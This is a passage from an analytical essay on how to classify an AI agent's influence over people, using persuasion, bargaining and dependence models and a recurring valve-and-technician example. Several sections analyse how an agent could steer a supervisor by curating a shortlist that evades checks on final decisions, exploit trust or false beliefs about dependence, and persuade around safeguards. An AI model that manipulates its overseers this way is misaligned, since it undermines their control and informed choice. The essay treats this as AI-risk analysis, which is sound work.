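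But the agent has to know the direction. An agent that keeps asking for what it wants gets 0.37 from the defiant person, which is worse than the 0.50 it would get from someone who ignored it. POWER doesn't show this difference because it assumes the best policy for every goal, and empowerment doesn't show it because it is defined without goals. Salge and colleagues do distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from the agent's own estimate of it, which a poor world model can distort. The table gives actual empowerment, which is the same whether or not the agent understands the person.

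Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a more general result of this type. In their simplest example, a person has two possible goals and an interface that delivers the intended one 90 per cent of the time. They then swap the connections, so that pursuing either goal delivers what pursuing the other would have delivered. With either interface, an observer of the outcomes learns 0.9 bits about the person's goal, but with the second the person never achieves it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also cite Siddharth Reddy and colleagues' earlier observation that scrambling the keys of a control interface does not change how much information the key presses give about the results.

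Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that only a measure of attainment can guarantee that people keep the ability to get what they want. For this, they favour measuring how likely a person would be to reach each goal if that person pursued it as we expect. The last column of the table is closer to such a measure, and it distinguishes obedience from defiance.

Empowerment does have an advantage over Touchette and Lloyd's entropy measure from the previous section. Their measure counted the text agent's argument as a loss of control, even though the argument raised the chance of an open valve from 0.1 to 0.7. Empowerment compares the agent's actions with each other, so it is positive when the argument makes a difference, and here it is about 0.30 bits.

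However, empowerment in its original form also requires the agent to perceive the result. In one of the grid worlds that Salge and colleagues describe, an agent can push a box but can't sense it, and its empowerment is the same everywhere, as if there were no box. Likewise, a text agent that is never told what happened to the valve has no empowerment over it, even if the technician follows every instruction. That seems wrong for a measure of capability, since the valve opens whether or not the agent finds out. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the states of the world directly, in a model where everyone can see them.

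### Who classifies influence as a capability

Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is about AI systems with three properties. The first, advanced capability, means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, business, military and political strategy, engineering, and persuasion and manipulation. The second is the ability to make and carry out plans. The third, strategic awareness, means that the system's models of the world represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over humans with reasonable accuracy.

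Carlsmith lists persuasion as a capability, separately from an accurate picture of the world. I don't think this directly supports the view, because "capability" has a broader meaning in that list than in the division between capability and knowledge. Scientific research is on the list too, and a scientist's success depends on knowledge as well as on the actions available in a laboratory. The list includes influence as one of the things an AI system can be good at, without specifying how much of that skill consists of knowing things.

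Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, are closer to the narrow sense. One of the four dimensions on which they rate AI agents is efficacy, the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal impact on it. They distinguish three types of environment. In a simulated environment, such as a board game on a computer, the agent's actions affect only the simulation. In a physical environment, the agent can move objects without human help. Mediated environments fall between these two, because the agent can affect the outside world only through human intermediaries, who have to interpret its outputs, make decisions or act on them.

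They rate efficacy from 0 to 5 by combining the type of environment with the amount of control:

| Control over the environment | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

ChatGPT-3.5, which could only chat, gets a 2 because it can influence what people think and decide. A Waymo self-driving car gets a 4. An agent with comprehensive control over what people do would also get a 4, one level above a robot with constrained physical abilities. This scoring follows the capability view in counting action through humans as causal impact, but such action always scores one level lower than comparable physical action.

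Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give no argument for a discount of exactly one level, and they describe the table as initial guidance whose weightings may need adjusting. The valve case also shows a gap in their categories. If the text agent gives the job to the second AI agent, which operates the valve electronically, no human stands between the message and the valve, but the text agent doesn't operate the valve itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention empowerment as one way to measure an agent's control, and that formula would not distinguish between a human and an AI intermediary.

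OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, included persuasion among the dangerous capabilities to test for. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the threshold for the "Critical" level, which a model would reach if its content could convince almost anyone to act on certain beliefs. The threshold describes an effect on an audience, but the framework treated reaching it as a capability of the model.

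The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the persuasion category. Under it, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder, a capability now qualifies for tracking only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

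OpenAI said it removed persuasion because its risks don't meet the framework's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing and argued that the need for a response from society doesn't excuse OpenAI from responding as well. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI appeared to be moving away from persuasion as a core category of risk. But the removal is weak evidence against the view that influence is a capability, because a company can think a capability isn't dangerous enough to track and still consider it a capability.

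The framework may change again. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after a model called Astra came close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still assessed the model under the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement that moved persuasion out of it.

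### The same message and different people

The main difficulty for this view is that a message that works on one technician can fail on another. Suppose a plant has two technicians, one who complies nine times in ten and one who does the opposite nine times in ten, and each is equally likely to be on shift. If the agent can't tell which one it is writing to, its message works half the time and its empowerment is 0. If it can tell, its empowerment is 0.53 bits with either technician. The agent can send the same messages in both cases, so the capability can't be a property of the agent alone.

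Salge and colleagues report a general rule that covers this case. If an agent can't tell which situation it is in, its empowerment is at most the average it would have if it could tell, and it may be zero. As with the two helpers in the guessing game, the whole difference comes from knowing who will receive the message.

Defenders of the view can reply that all capabilities are relative to an environment. A key, for example, opens only some locks. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as "a property of the embodied agent–environment interface", not of the agent by itself. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about agency with the example of Mr Jones, who can water his grass by turning on a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency relative to a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around his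 garden. Defenders can argue that an agent's failure to persuade a stubborn technician doesn't show that it was never capable of persuasion, just as the broken sprinkler doesn't show that Mr Jones was never capable of watering his grass.

I think this reply succeeds, but it means that an agent's capability depends less on the agent itself than it first seemed to. Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* extends POWER to several agents by averaging over the strategies that the others follow. In its example of a team project, your POWER over the project is highest if your teammates do exactly what you want and lowest if they do their best to sabotage you. In the valve case, with random rewards as before, the same agent would have a POWER of 2/3 with a technician who always chose its preferred position and 1/3 with a saboteur.

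Stavrianos also proves a result about constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always another's loss. The players' POWER adds up to at least the fixed total, and to exactly that total only when everyone is playing their best response to everyone else. Two beginners at chess both have the power to win, because a perfect player in either one's place would beat the other. When one beginner improves, the other loses power without getting worse at chess. An AI system could lose power in the same way if its users learned to spot its tricks.

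This is a problem for anyone who wants to apply a test score to deployment, because a test of persuasion measures a model together with the people who took part. If participants in a study comply nine times in ten but people in deployment comply only seven times in ten, empowerment falls from 0.53 bits to 0.12, a loss of more than three-quarters, while POWER falls only from 0.63 to 0.57. A low score also does not prove that a model is safe, because a model that failed to convince strangers in a study could later talk to people who had come to trust it.

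Robot arms have this problem in a milder form. Engineers know that load, temperature and grip matter, and they can test each one and print the limits on a data sheet. Nobody has a comparable list for people. People also warn each other and change their minds about whom to believe, whereas both measures assume that the probabilities stay fixed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues accept a similar limit on their guarantees, which apply to a real person only as far as the model of that person is accurate.

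Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that the same underlying model may have a very different profile depending on its environment and tools. MacDermott and colleagues likewise note that a language model's influence depends heavily on whether it talks only to its developers or to millions of people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel see a case for reassessing agents regularly for each deployment. For persuasion, that would mean retesting a model whenever its audience changes, even if the model itself is unchanged.

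## The view that influence is a form of knowledge

The agent's influence over the obedient technician and the contrary one depended entirely on knowing which of them was on shift. Perhaps, then, influence consists of knowing something about people.

### Knowing what to write

On this view, an influential agent differs from one without influence only in knowing what to say, to whom and when. Anybody with a keyboard can type any message. If some paragraph would get a technician to open a valve, a ten-year-old could type it as easily as an expert negotiator. But the ten-year-old doesn't know which paragraph it is, that it should go to the night shift, or that it will work better just after the gauge has jumped.

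Physical abilities are different, since a weak person who learns exactly how a weightlifter lifts 200 kilograms still can't lift them. But someone who learns exactly what a persuasive person would write can write it too, and should get the same result. If passing on the knowledge is enough to pass on the ability, it is natural to say the ability was knowledge. The channel with the 50-bit password is a similar case, since every sender could type the password but only one knew it.

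Richens and colleagues' theorem also seems to support this view, but only in part. It implies that an agent that can get many different things done through a helper must be able to predict the helper. Such an agent therefore needs knowledge, but it may need other things as well.

The comparison with the weightlifter holds only if the result depends on the words alone. "Open the valve" may work when the shift supervisor writes it and fail when the ten-year-old does, even if both know the same things.

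### Expert and informational power

In 1959 the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven defined social power as the potential to change another person's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour, and listed five bases for it. Reward power comes from being able to give people things they want, and coercive power from being able to punish them. Legitimate power comes from a position that others feel obliged to obey. Referent power comes from other people's admiration, and expert power from what a person knows or seems to know. In 1965 Raven added informational power, which comes from the content of what somebody says.

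Expert and informational power are easy to confuse. A patient who takes a medicine because a doctor recommended it is responding to expert power. If the patient is instead convinced by the doctor's explanation of how the medicine works, that is informational power, and the patient may keep taking the medicine after forgetting who explained it.

Informational power fits the knowledge view well. The influence comes from what the agent says, so anyone who knew what to say could have the same effect. An agent can also lose this power easily, because explaining its reasons gives the information away.

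Expert power fits this view less well than its name suggests, because the expertise doesn't have to be genuine. A fraud posing as a doctor has expert power over a patient who believes the act, even if the fraud understands medicine very poorly, so this power need not come from the knowledge component. The other four bases don't look like knowledge at all, though an agent may need knowledge to use them well. For instance, someone who holds what another person needs may get little from it until they notice that the other person depends on them.

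### Formal and real authority

Economics offers the view better support. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In their model, real authority goes to whoever has the information. It works as follows:

1. A boss employs a subordinate to look into several possible projects. The projects look alike at first, and at least one would be very bad for each of them, so neither would pick one at random.
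2. Both put effort into finding out what the projects would bring. The boss learns everything with probability *E* and otherwise nothing. The subordinate learns everything with probability *e* and otherwise nothing.
3. If the subordinate is informed, he recommends the project he likes best.
4. If the boss is informed, she picks her own favourite, whatever he recommended. If she isn't, she approves his recommendation, because she expects to gain something from it and might do much worse by choosing for herself.

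Suppose *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.8. The boss makes the choice 20 per cent of the time, and the subordinate's recommendation goes through 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the time. In the remaining 16 per cent, neither is informed and nothing happens. The subordinate has no right to decide, yet he determines the outcome more than three times as often as the boss. A boss with too many projects to supervise has less time to learn about each one, so *E* falls and she loses more control.

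The subordinate also has a reason to protect his advantage. Suppose he has early information that would make the boss's research easier. Aghion and Tirole show that he gains from sharing it only if β is greater than *e*, where β is the average fraction of his best possible benefit that he gets when she chooses. If *e* is 0.8, he won't share it unless her favourite project would give him, on average, more than 80 per cent of what his own would.

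The same thing could happen at the plant if the supervisor has the final say over the valves but has forty alarms to deal with, and only the text agent has time to read the sensor logs. If the supervisor approves whatever the agent recommends, the agent has real authority over the valves.

However, the subordinate's influence depends on more than his knowledge. The boss approves his recommendations only because their interests overlap enough for her to expect a gain. Even when she is uninformed, she can also use her formal authority to obtain some of his knowledge. In a variation that Aghion and Tirole describe, one of the projects that matter to the subordinate would lose the boss money. If he can prove what he knows, she can refuse to approve anything until he gives her evidence that rules that project out.

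### The prosecutor's test

If influence were knowledge, a persuader who knew no more than the audience should have no influence. The courtroom example that Kamenica reviews, from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), is a counterexample.

The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, and therefore convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put that probability at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses a test that returns "guilty" or "innocent" with probabilities that depend on whether the defendant is guilty. As before, the judge knows how the test works and sees the result.

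Of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge acquits them all if there is no test, and convicts only the 30 if the test is perfectly accurate. The prosecutor does best with a test that reports "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and, with probability 3/7, for each innocent one, which adds 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. A judge who sees a "guilty" result knows that the chance of guilt is 30 in 60, which is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts all 60.

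| Test | Convictions per 100 defendants | Correct verdicts per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| Perfectly accurate | 30 | 100 |
| Best for the prosecutor | 60 | 70 |

No test can do better for the prosecutor. The judge's beliefs after the test must average to the 0.3 they started from, and each conviction needs a belief of at least 0.5, so the judge can convict at most 0.3/0.5 = 60 per cent of the time. The judge interprets the test correctly but gains nothing from it, since the number of correct verdicts is the same as with no test.

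The prosecutor has no information that the judge lacks, though this looks at first like power through information. They start with the same belief, the prosecutor chooses the test before learning anything about the truth, and they see the result together. The 60 convictions come from the prosecutor's control over which test to run and the judge's trust that it ran as described. Kamenica makes a similar point about schools that raise their students' job prospects by giving vague grades. The school may already know how able each student is, but with a large student body this "will not matter" as long as employers know the grading policy.

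Alonso and Câmara (2017), in *On the Value of Persuasion by Experts*, prove that private information never helps a prosecutor win more often if the prosecutor can choose a perfectly accurate test and weaken it at will. Private information can even hurt. A shop that could let customers find out everything about a product may do worse with expert sales staff, because the shop loses its ability to hide things from customers.

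The result changes when the tests are limited. In Alonso and Câmara's example, a defendant has a secret account in country A or country B, with equal chances, and the money in it is equally likely to be clean or corrupt. The judge convicts only if certain that the money is corrupt, and the prosecutor can investigate the banks of only one country. An uninformed prosecutor picks the right country half the time and gets a conviction 25 per cent of the time. A prosecutor who privately knows where the account is gets a conviction 50 per cent of the time. This knowledge doubles the prosecutor's influence, but it would have no effect without the power to investigate.

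The prosecutor also needs to know something about the judge. If the judge required a probability of 0.6, the test designed for 0.5 would never produce a conviction. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues study how much a persuader loses by not knowing what the audience wants in *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021). When there are many possible states of the world and the persuader knows nothing about how the audience feels about them, no method gives a worthwhile guarantee. But if the persuader knows only how the audience ranks the states, some method always comes within 1/*e* (about 37 percentage points) of the chance of success that full knowledge would give.

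In the courtroom, knowing the ranking means knowing that the judge would rather convict the guilty than the innocent. A prosecutor who knows only this can get 30 convictions, because a perfectly accurate test works on any judge who convicts when certain. To get 60, the prosecutor must also know the judge's threshold. A persuader can also know less than the audience about the case itself. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) studies an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know how common guilt is and faces a judge who does. It works out optimal tests for problems with two possible states.

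The example removes any advantage in knowledge of the case but leaves the prosecutor with some knowledge of the judge. It still counts against the simple form of the view, because the prosecutor's control over the test is a matter of which actions are available, and the judge's trust is a fact about the judge.

### Cheap talk

In the reverse case, the persuader knows more than the audience but can't commit to anything. Economists call this cheap talk, because sending a message has no direct effect on payoffs and nobody can check what it says. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model.

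Suppose the text agent can read a pressure gauge that the technician can't see. The gauge runs from 0 to 100, with every reading equally likely. The technician wants to open the valve by a percentage equal to the reading, and the agent wants it opened 10 points further. For each, the harm from a wrong setting grows with the square of its distance from the setting they want.

The technician can't believe exact figures, because the agent would then add 10 to every reading. The agent can still say truthfully whether the reading is above or below 30. The technician then opens the valve to the middle of the reported range, which is 15 for "below" and 65 for "above". When the reading is exactly 30, the agent would like 40, which is 25 points from either setting, so it doesn't care which message it sends. It prefers 15 at any lower reading and 65 at any higher one, so it has no reason to lie.

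Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, from a graduate course at MIT, derives the general rule for this case. As the gap between what the two parties want grows, the technician can believe fewer different messages:

| How much further the agent wants the valve opened | Largest number of different messages the technician can believe |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 |
| 5 points | 3 |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1, which conveys nothing |

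The agent reads the gauge perfectly in every row, and its model of the technician is equally good in every row. Its influence still shrinks to nothing as their interests diverge, so something other than knowledge must explain the difference. The agent is also worse off as a result, since before it reads the gauge, it would prefer the technician to be able to believe more messages.

Cheap talk would be even worse for the prosecutor. Suppose the prosecutor knows whether the defendant is guilty but can only say so. If saying "guilty" led to convictions, the prosecutor would say it every time, so the judge would learn nothing from it, still put the probability of guilt at 0.3, and acquit. A prosecutor who controls the test gets 60 convictions in 100 cases without knowing which defendants are guilty.

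Cheap talk can work even when the speaker wants the same thing whatever the truth is. In an example that Wolitzky reviews, a seller has two products and wants the buyer to buy either one. The seller knows what each is worth to the buyer and says which is better. The buyer can believe this because the seller doesn't care which one sells, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The whole gain depends on the seller's knowledge, but it also depends on the seller having no reason to lie about which product is better.

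Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, connect the two models. In their model, a report goes out as announced with some probability, which they call its credibility, and otherwise the sender secretly chooses what it says. In their example, a head of state wants a firm to invest and asks the central bank to report on the economy. The firm can invest 2, 1 or nothing, and would invest 1 without a report. If the bank is fully credible, the best report for the head of state raises average investment to 1.5. At a credibility of 2/3, the best report raises it to 1.33, and at any lower credibility it stays at 1.

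In the courtroom, the corresponding limit is 4/7. If the laboratory follows the announced procedure at least that often, and the prosecutor dictates the result the rest of the time, the prosecutor can still get 60 convictions by announcing a more accurate test to make up for the dictated results. Below 4/7, even a perfectly accurate official test can't raise the judge's belief to 0.5, and convictions fall to 0. A small loss of trust can therefore eliminate the prosecutor's influence without changing what the prosecutor knows.

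### Payment and orders

Kamenica and Gentzkow's model excludes payments from the prosecutor to the judge. The text agent can pay the technician, and if it does, it needs only a much cruder model of the person it is trying to influence.

Suppose the technician will open the valve for some minimum payment, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the agent can make one offer. An agent with 100 can offer all of it and be sure of success. If it knew the minimum, it would pay only 50 on average, but it would succeed no more often. An agent with 60 that doesn't know the minimum can offer all 60 and succeed 60 per cent of the time. Knowing the minimum wouldn't improve its chances, because it could still afford the technician only when the minimum was 60 or less. Another 40 would make success certain whether or not it knew the minimum.

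Knowledge matters more when the agent has several people to pay. Suppose it has 100 to spend on two such technicians, each with a valve, and can make each one offer. An agent that knows both prices opens 1.5 valves on average. An agent that knows neither can still average 1.25, five-sixths as many, by offering the first technician 50 and the second whatever remains.

Designers of payment schemes rely on this sort of robustness. Babichenko and colleagues mention linear contracts, which pay a worker a fixed share of the results, as a well-known example with robustness properties. Such a contract can be reasonable for an employer who doesn't know exactly what the worker can do.

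Orders can work with an even cruder model of the person receiving them. Aghion and Tirole quote Herbert Simon's 1951 term "area of acceptance", which means much the same as the zone of indifference. If opening valves is within the technician's area of acceptance, the supervisor can order it without knowing what the technician believes about the pressure. An outsider who understood the technician perfectly could write the same order and have it ignored. The outsider could pretend to be the supervisor, but that works only because the supervisor already has authority.

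### Whether the view can be tested

Defenders of the view can reply that choosing a workable offer is itself knowledge. The agent had to know that technicians like money, that 100 would be enough, and that this technician could reach the valve. The supervisor had to know that the order fell within the area of acceptance.

Influence does depend on knowledge, but nearly every deliberate success depends on some correct belief about what will work. A robot arm that opens a valve, for example, needs accurate information about where the valve is and which way it turns. If that is enough to make influence a form of knowledge, lifting a weight is a form of knowledge too, and the division between capability and knowledge disappears even for an agent that works alone. The view also becomes unfalsifiable, because its defenders can count every success as proof that the agent knew enough and every failure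 as proof that it didn't.

To be testable, the view has to specify the agent's knowledge before anyone checks whether the agent succeeded. A researcher can then vary that knowledge while keeping the agent's money, position and available messages the same, and vice versa. The view passes this test in the case of the two technicians, where success depended on knowing who was on shift. It fails in the case of the single technician who wants to be paid, because knowing the exact price didn't change the chance of success, but a bigger budget did. Cheap talk also counts against the view, since the agent's influence there varied while its knowledge stayed the same.

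Defenders could limit the view to agents that have only text to work with. Without money or position, such an agent has few advantages besides knowledge, so differences in knowledge may explain much of why some agents are more persuasive than others. Experiments would be needed to tell whether successful persuaders actually model the people they persuade. Even this narrower claim leaves out trust. If the technician has learned to ignore the agent's messages, the agent may be unable to get the valve opened even if it knows exactly which argument would have convinced them.

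## The view that influence is a separate, relational component

A third view treats influence as a separate component of power that exists only in the relation between agents. A technician who distrusts the text agent, for example, may ignore its messages but act on the same words from a colleague. Because trust holds between two parties, it is hard to count as a property of either one.

### Power to and power over

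*Macht und Metamacht* ("Power and Metapower"; Iorio, 2008) distinguishes two ways of talking about power. "Power to" connects an agent with something it can do, as when a company's supervisory board has the power to suspend a dividend. "Power over" connects an agent with another agent, as when a dictator has power over a population. The capability view describes the text agent's power to get the valve opened, while the relational view starts from its power over the technician.

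Iorio argues that power over people is only a special case of the power to do things, in which an agent can do them with other people's help or despite their opposition. The text agent gets the valve opened with the technician's help, and a robot that pushed past the technician would open it despite the technician's opposition. Morriss defends a similar position in *A response to Pamela Pansardi*. Morriss regards people's dependence on each other as a substantive point about human life that doesn't change the concept of power as an ability.

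Even so, some abilities come from outside the agent who has them. Iorio's example is a football referee, who can award a penalty or send a player off as soon as they take up the role, without learning anything or getting any stronger. The ability comes from the referee's position in a practice with rules. Power over others could likewise be an ability that can't be explained by describing the agent alone.

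In *Power* (1938), the philosopher Bertrand Russell separated power over people from power over matter and listed three ways to influence a person. The first is direct force on the body, as in imprisonment. The second is rewards and punishments, such as giving or withholding a job. The third is influence on opinion. Russell included habits created by military drill in this third category, even though a drilled soldier acts without first forming an opinion.

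Trade belongs under rewards and punishments. Persuasion and most manipulation belong under opinion. Delegation to the second AI agent, which its operators set up to take orders, is closest to drill. Forcing the technician's hands around the wheel is more like power over matter, since the technician makes no choice.

### Who needs whom

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, stated the relational view in its strongest form. Power, he wrote, is "a property of the social relation" and not an attribute of the actor, so it means nothing to say that somebody has power without saying over whom. His central equation is

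*P*<sub>ab</sub> = *D*<sub>ba</sub>

where *P*<sub>ab</sub> is A's power over B, measured by how much resistance from B it could overcome, and *D*<sub>ba</sub> is B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B cares about goals that A can help with, and falls with how easily B can achieve them elsewhere. A home builder, for example, depends more on a lender if the builder badly wants the house, and less if other lenders are available. Emerson thought that dependence covered most, if not all, of French and Raven's bases of power.

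On Emerson's account, the technician has power over the text agent, because the agent needs the technician to open the valve. The agent has power over the technician only if it controls something that the technician wants and can't easily get elsewhere.

Emerson also observed that power relations often form circles. A supervisor may dominate a technician, who dominates a supplier, who dominates the supervisor. This couldn't happen if each had a single amount of power and the larger amount always won. But the same circle occurs in rock-paper-scissors, where each player's move is a property of that player. The circle shows that one number per agent isn't enough to describe power, but it doesn't show that the relation contains anything beyond what the parties bring to it.

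Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022), in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, explain the relation by starting with the personal power of each agent, human or artificial. An agent has the power to achieve a goal, at a given time and in a given context, if its abilities and resources make success highly probable.

The next step is objective dependence, in which one agent lacks the power to achieve one of its goals and another agent has that power. This can be true without either agent knowing it. The text agent can't turn the wheel and the technician can, so the agent depends on the technician for the valve. Falcone and Castelfranchi also count cases in which the agent could achieve the goal alone but would find it less convenient.

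Dependence can run in both directions. Suppose the technician needs a fault report before the end of the shift and only the text agent can write it in time. Each then needs the other for a different goal. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this reciprocal dependence, and it is the basis of exchange. If instead both want to prevent an explosion, and the agent has to interpret the sensors while the technician turns the wheel, their dependence is mutual. Because they share a goal, neither has a reason to cheat the other.

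An agent may also depend on several others. If either the technician or the second AI agent can open the valve, the text agent needs only one of them, and neither has much power over it. If the valve has two locks and the technician and the second agent each hold one key, the text agent needs both of them, and either can prevent it from getting the valve opened.

Falcone and Castelfranchi use these patterns to measure an agent's negotiating potential. Each potential partner who also needs something from the agent adds to this potential, by an amount that depends on how able the two parties are. They divide this amount by 1 + *p*, where *p* is the number of competitors who want that partner's help and have something to offer in return. A fully able partner adds 1 if there are no such competitors and 1/2 if there is one.

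Theorists disagree about where such relations lead. Emerson thought unequal relations were unstable. The weaker party might come to care less about what the stronger one offers, or find it elsewhere. The stronger party might also come to care more about what the weaker one offers, or lose its other sources. But Castelfranchi (2015), in *Some Issues on Power Cognitive Foundation, Complex Dynamics, Social Functions*, argues that agents can accumulate and transfer power, and that the spontaneous trend is towards inequality.

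### One item and three markets

Suppose an agent has one item to sell, worth nothing to the agent but 100 to a buyer. In another of his MIT lectures, *Bargaining and Intermediation in Networks*, Wolitzky (2022) works out what each side should get, depending on who else is in the market.

With one seller and one buyer, any price from 0 to 100 leaves both at least as well off as they would be without a deal, and classical economics doesn't determine which price they will agree on. If they take turns making offers and are equally and extremely patient, they split the value evenly, so the seller gets 50.

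If a second buyer who also values the item at 100 arrives, the seller gets 100. At any lower price, say 90, the buyer who missed out could offer 91, and both that buyer and the seller would be better off. The bidding stops only at 100. If there are instead two sellers and one buyer, each seller would undercut the other at any price above 0, so the original seller gets nothing.

| Market | Seller's gain in theory | Typical gain in experiments | Seller's negotiating potential |
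|---|---|---|---|
| One seller, one buyer | 50 | About 50 | 1 |
| One seller, two buyers | 100 | 80 to 90 | 2 |
| Two sellers, one buyer | 0 | 5 to 10 | 1/2 |

The third column shows results that Wolitzky reports for people who bargained in similar positions in laboratory networks. These results were less extreme than the theory predicts, but the differences between positions were still very large. The last column shows Falcone and Castelfranchi's measure, assuming that everyone is fully able to do their part. The measure ranks the three markets correctly but doesn't predict the prices.

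In all three markets, the seller has the same item, wants money just as much, and understands the market equally well. Its gain still varies from 0 to 100, depending on whether somebody else is there. This is the best argument for a relational component, because the seller's own capability, knowledge and values don't explain the difference.

A seller's place in a chain can matter in the same way. Suppose there is one buyer, whom the seller can reach only through resellers, and each pair in the chain splits the gain from its deal evenly. The seller then gets 25 if there is one reseller and 12.5 if there are two. As evidence, Wolitzky cites a 2009 study by Olken and Barron, who sent assistants to ride with truckers in Aceh, Indonesia, and record the bribes the drivers paid at checkpoints along the main road.

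### False beliefs about dependence

People bargain according to their beliefs about the market, and those beliefs may be wrong. Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore add subjective dependence, which is what each agent believes about who needs whom. These beliefs determine whom the parties approach and what terms they accept, but objective dependence determines whether a deal will get them what they need.

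An agent can therefore gain real bargaining power from another agent's false belief. Suppose a seller faces one buyer, who wrongly believes that another buyer is waiting outside. The buyer may agree to pay nearly 100 for an item that would otherwise have sold for 50. The seller gains almost 50 from this mistake, and keeps it unless the buyer finds out in time.

Beliefs about ability can have the same effect. A technician may open the valve as a favour to the text agent because they think only the agent can explain a fault code, though the explanation is printed inside the cabinet door. If the agent can't explain the code either, the technician gets nothing in return, but may already have opened the valve.

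Falcone and Castelfranchi describe several ways an agent can make others depend on it more. It can take away a skill or resource that they rely on, or make them think they have lost it. It can give them a new desire that they can't satisfy alone. It can also lower their opinion of its competitors or raise their opinion of itself. Most of these methods work by changing beliefs, whether or not the new beliefs are true.

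Falcone and Castelfranchi also argue that an agent doesn't really have a power unless it knows it does, because it has to believe it can achieve a goal before it will decide to pursue it. An agent can therefore gain power by becoming aware of what it can already do, without acquiring any skills or resources, and they call this "a cognitive power". For example, a seller who has heard from only one of two interested buyers may settle for 50. Learning about the other buyer lets the seller hold out for 100. That increase belongs to the knowledge component, since it comes entirely from a more accurate picture of the market.

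However, an agent can affect others without knowing it. *Interdependence*, a University of Connecticut web page, gives the example of Mary, who is new in town and wants company. She may go out with Abe even if she doesn't like him much, and may offer to pay for his bowling, because he is her only way to meet people. According to the page, Abe has more power over Mary than she has over him, and he needn't know any of this.

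In a similar case from Iorio, a man controls a village's water supply, and the local teacher gives the man's children better marks than they deserve. If the man doesn't know about this, Iorio credits him only with power over the water. Iorio's "metapower" is about effects of this kind, where people act differently because they know an agent has a power, even if the agent never uses it.

"Power" is used here in two senses. Mary pays for the bowling whether or not Abe understands why, so he can affect her without being aware of it. But he can't plan around her dependence or demand more until he notices it. If power is what an agent can deliberately bring about, awareness is part of it. Somebody who wants to protect Mary has to consider both kinds of power.

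### Control over the options

A decision-maker can depend on another agent for its list of options as well as for goods or services. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, argue that control over this list is a kind of power distinct from the authority to act. They define selection power as the capacity to influence outcomes by shaping which options exist, controlling which of them the decision-maker sees, and framing the reasons for and against each one. They rate an AI system's autonomy separately for thinking, selecting and acting, rather than on a single scale.

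Suppose the plant has ten permissible maintenance plans, and the supervisor will choose one. The text agent has no authority to carry out any of them, but it prepares a shortlist of three, from which the supervisor chooses the plan she likes best. If the agent knows her preferences, it can get her to choose any of her eight favourite plans by listing that plan with two she likes less.

A veto limits this power but doesn't remove it. If the supervisor would rather do nothing than accept any of her bottom four plans, the agent can still get her to accept any of the other six. She never has to overrule the agent, and every plan it shows her is permissible, so a check on the final decision would not detect a problem. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz similarly argue that an AI system can leave out valid options before a filter is applied, so a filter applied only to its actions would miss the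 omission.

The calculation assumes that the supervisor considers only the shortlist. If she already knows about her favourite plan, she can choose it, and the agent has no influence over the result. Selection power fits Emerson's account well because it depends on how easily she can find options elsewhere. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz assume a human who makes the final decision but is influenced by the options and reasons presented. They did not test how real people respond to such lists.

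There are good practical reasons to regulate selection separately from action. A plant could let an agent analyse the sensor data and have somebody else draw up the shortlist. But this doesn't make selection a new component of power. Preparing the list is an action available to the agent, and choosing the right two plans to list beside the one it prefers requires knowledge of the supervisor, who makes the final choice.

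### Whether the relation adds anything

Falcone and Castelfranchi's definitions suggest that the relational component isn't basic. They define objective dependence as one agent's lack of a power combined with another agent's possession of it. Anyone who knew every agent's abilities and wants could work out who objectively depends on whom, and if they also knew everyone's beliefs, they could work out subjective dependence. Emerson's two variables can be derived similarly, because how much B cares about a goal is part of B's values, and how easily B can achieve it elsewhere depends on what B and other people can do.

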